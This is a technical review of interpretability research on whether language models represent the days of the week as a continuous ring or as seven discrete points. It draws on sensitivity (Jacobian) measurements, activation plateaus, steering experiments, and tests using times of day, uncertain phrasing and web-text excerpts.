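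Two kinds of evidence would suggest that the points between days mean something to the network. The first is that some ordinary input produces activations at those points. The second is that moving an activation to one of them changes the output as an intermediate value would. The weekday swaps in Mistral and Llama can't provide either kind, because they only moved activations from one known day to another.

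### Very early on Monday

The main evidence for continuity comes from Engels and colleagues. They gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined "very early" or "very late" with each day of the week, and projected the layer-30 activations onto the top two principal components of the day-name activations. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

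Without such modifiers, they had found nothing between neighbouring days. The points clustered at the corners of a heptagon.

Their experiment has no control phrases, so any two words before the day might have caused the shift. It also has no intervention, so the shift might not affect how the model uses the time.

### Plateaus in activation space

One of the new tests relies on *activation plateaus*, which are regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions. For activations from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations showed no such plateau.

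In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output of a small Qwen model stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and with model size.

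The feed-forward blocks seem to produce the plateaus. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, each extra layer between the edit and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks fixed removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference.

They measured sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, a table J whose entry Jₐᵦ is the change in coordinate a of a later activation per unit change in coordinate b of an earlier one. Its *Frobenius norm* combines all the entries into one number:

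‖J‖ = √(Σ Jₐᵦ²).

If the earlier activation has d coordinates, ‖J‖/√d is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the response to a tiny step in a random direction, divided by the size of the step. It is low on a plateau and high at a jump.

### Seven minima around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted a closed spline through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation at the day's token around this ring in layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, mostly in layer 28. Equal steps around the ring changed the output much less near each day than between days.

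They then computed the Jacobian at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. Sensitivity has seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity also continue outwards past the ring, so the paper calls them spokes. As with the earlier interventions off the circle, seven separate day detectors would produce a similar pattern.

The table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation is between days than at them, for small steps in different directions.

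| Direction of the small step | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large along the ring but small overall, because the Frobenius norm averages over 4,096 dimensions and very few of them run along the ring. The map of seven minima in Llama therefore reflects a difference of only about 12%. In GPT-2 XL, hardly any pattern appears except along the ring.

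One possible explanation for the seven peaks is that the output contains seven separate words for the days. The chosen sentences reduce this problem, since the day names get only about 2% of the next-token probability at the point of measurement, compared with 74% for arithmetic questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" When Gupta and colleagues also removed the day names from the output, the effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other words showed the same seven peaks.

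Whether steering produces a staircase or a smooth change depends on where one steers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in late layers, and the answer moved smoothly from day to day. On the same arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues found steps when they steered at the day's token in layer 2 and a smooth change when they steered at the answer position in layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28, so blending two activations there leads fairly directly to a blend of two answers. A smooth response that late is weak evidence about whether earlier layers treat the day as a continuous quantity.

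However, the rings differ in more than depth, because the one at the day's token represents the day in the question and the one at the answer position represents the result.

### Steps from a continuous circle

A network that stores a continuous angle can also produce a staircase. The softmax readout from the steering example multiplies each dot product by 5. The table compares it with a readout that multiplies by 30, with both applied to the same point as it moves along the flat weekday circle from Monday to Tuesday.

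| Distance moved towards Tuesday | Probability of Tuesday, multiplier 5 | Probability of Tuesday, multiplier 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0% |
| One quarter | 26% | 0.3% |
| Half | 48% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 69% | 99.7% |
| All the way | 76% | 100% |

With the larger multiplier, the output jumps near the halfway point, even though the circle is unchanged. The staircase is therefore evidence about how later layers read the ring. It doesn't show whether the activations for ordinary text fill the ring or leave gaps, so Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that might land in any gaps.

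### Where the time of day goes

The obvious possibility is that points between two days on the ring represent times of day. If the ring represented time continuously and each day's average fell at noon, 11 p.m. on Monday would lie almost halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times and all seven days. The first principal component mostly tracked the time, while the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third components. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

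The remaining 0.2% did follow the pattern Engels and colleagues had reported. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. On a ring where a day spans about 51 degrees, 6.3 degrees would correspond to roughly three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

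They then tested whether the small shift changes the hour the model predicts. Prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" end just before an hour, so one can work out the predicted hour from the next-token probabilities. The 84 prompts combined 12 sentence openings with the seven days of the week.

| Change to the activation at the day's token | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
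| Up to halfway to a neighbouring day, along the ring | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Same distance in a random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Same distance along the off-ring part of the "late minus early" difference | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

Moving halfway along the ring to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. If the points between days represented the times between them, the move should have pushed the prediction towards midnight. The model does store the time of day at the day's token, but in a direction almost unrelated to the ring.

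This is the strongest evidence in the paper. It explains the earlier observation instead of just contradicting it, and it doesn't depend on any theory of plateaus. Its main gap is that the earlier observation came from Mistral, while the time-of-day results come from Llama.

### Unsure between Monday and Wednesday

Points between days might instead represent uncertainty. A model that assigns equal probability to Monday and Wednesday could use the point halfway between them on the ring, but that point would also mean Tuesday. It could instead average the two days' representations, as in the belief triangles that small transformers learn. The average would also lie in Tuesday's direction, but at 0.62 of the ring's radius.

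Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The prompts covered every pair of days and five levels of preference, from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to "sometimes" for both. The researchers recorded the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

Instead, each activation stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards as the preference became more balanced. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43 at an even split, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. The same pattern appeared with five other kinds of wording, including percentages and odds.

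Separating the two groups before averaging was important because an average can make a gap look occupied. If half the activations lie at Monday and half at Wednesday, their average points at Tuesday, although no single activation is near it.

The test is least clear for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly. This is a problem because a point between Monday and Tuesday is the most natural place on a ring to represent uncertainty between them. A reading at the full stop might also miss where the model represents its uncertainty, since Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name.

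### Weekdays in ordinary text

Testing candidates one at a time can't rule out that the gaps represent something nobody thought of. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest.

At first the gaps between days looked well filled, because activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

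To interpret the scatter, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations for the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven, which removes any shift that the text applies equally to all days. A rotation around the ring would remain, because rotating all seven points around the centre does not change their average.

The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. So the preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it. Even if all the remaining scatter ran around the ring, it would be only about 13 degrees.

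In a plot of activations from varied text, an activation can appear to lie between Monday and Tuesday on an average ring when it is exactly at Monday on the ring for its own context.

But the excerpts can't show everything that might fill the gaps. English usually puts the time after the day, as in "Monday morning" or "Tuesday at five". The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't depend on a later word. A rare meaning could also fall in the gaps but appear in too few excerpts to affect the overall scatter.

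### How well does low sensitivity identify ordinary activations?

Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity near the days as a sign that ordinary activations occur there and not between them. They acknowledge that the causes of plateaus are poorly understood and that this sign may be unreliable. Other results suggest their caution is justified.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder directions, which supports the interpretation. But *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones did sit in regions of low sensitivity. In a single layer, the sensitivity around them looked the same as around real activations.

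Finlayson and colleagues could tell real activations from artificial ones by looking at pairs. After several layers, a barrier of high sensitivity separated two real activations, while two artificial ones usually lay in the same region. The height of the barrier identified real pairs with an AUC of at least 0.94 in three models.

Finlayson and colleagues took their real activations from randomly chosen words in random documents. If barriers are normal between any two unrelated activations, finding one between Monday and Tuesday shows only that the model treats them as different, as expected. The two could still be connected by another route, through a chain of closely related activations. Finlayson and colleagues expect the picture to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, and suggest that these may lie on a low-dimensional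 manifold.

The high sensitivity may also depend on the choice of curve, because infinitely many smooth loops pass through the same seven points. Real weekday loops bend through several dimensions, so a loop that the model uses could diverge from the spline between the days. Gupta and colleagues concede that their result might be specific to their spline, but reply that this would also be a problem for the method they are testing, since Wurgaft and colleagues relied on a spline too.

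Sensitivity also depends on direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) turned activations in six models towards concepts such as wealth and gender. Activations had to turn slightly further to leave the plateau when the target was a mixture of two concepts than when it was a single concept. A path from Monday to Tuesday follows the difference between two concepts, so the network may be sensitive along it for reasons unrelated to whether its points are ordinary. The random-direction row of the table is a useful check on this, and the contrast there is only 1.09 in Llama and disappears in GPT-2 XL.

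Low sensitivity may still be useful for choosing where to steer. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the deepest minimum of sensitivity in the steering direction. On text from a different source than the one used for tuning, 6.6% of the output was non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% at the best fixed strength. However, English and Chinese are separate categories, and the researchers were not trying to reach a point between them.

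### Concepts that have values in between

Only seven days of the week appear in text, so little in training would lead a model to learn anything between them. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and they leave concepts such as colour to future work. Their paper is also recent, so other groups have had little time to respond.

Sarfati and colleagues' number task is a better candidate for a continuous curve. An experimenter can give the model numbers with a mean of 350, 360 or 362.5, so intermediate values also produce ordinary activations. They note that nobody would expect probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons to vary as smoothly as the probes for the mean did.

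A sensitivity map of that curve could show whether its minima are real. If they appeared only at the means used to fit the curve, and moved when the researcher chose different means, they would be a by-product of the fitting. Any plateaus in a truly continuous code shouldn't depend on the choice of means. The same test would suit temperature, since almost any whole number of degrees appears in text.

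Probability is harder to predict. "Sixty percent" is as easy to write as "fifty percent", but the uncertainty prompts suggest that Llama may represent a divided expectation as a weaker version of one option. A model could have a smooth scale of probability without having a smooth path between the options.

Images can supply the colours between the named ones. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gave vision-language models sequences of 11 images that changed gradually, for example from yellow through orange to red, or from a standing figure to a lying one. The activations, measured along directions for the named concepts, changed in a way consistent with continuity. Training on words could instead have forced the images into separate categories. This result describes where the activations lie, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the models' answers follow the intermediate shades.

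*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) makes the broader claim that language models have meaningful embeddings between those of known tokens. In one experiment, it shortened the "duration" of a repeated word in Llama 3 8B, so that the model received, in effect, fractions of a token, which no text could contain. When asked to count the words, the model still answered in whole numbers, giving each one from 1 to 4 as the duration changed.

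Tests that accept any valid value also can't show whether the points between known values mean anything to the network. In MAxBench, Appapogu and colleagues drew points from anywhere on the weekday curve, including between days, and checked whether the model then wrote about a weekday. A model that divided the curve into seven segments, one for each day, would pass, because every point would still lead to a weekday. A test of continuity needs an output that can take intermediate values, such as an hour, a temperature or a shade.
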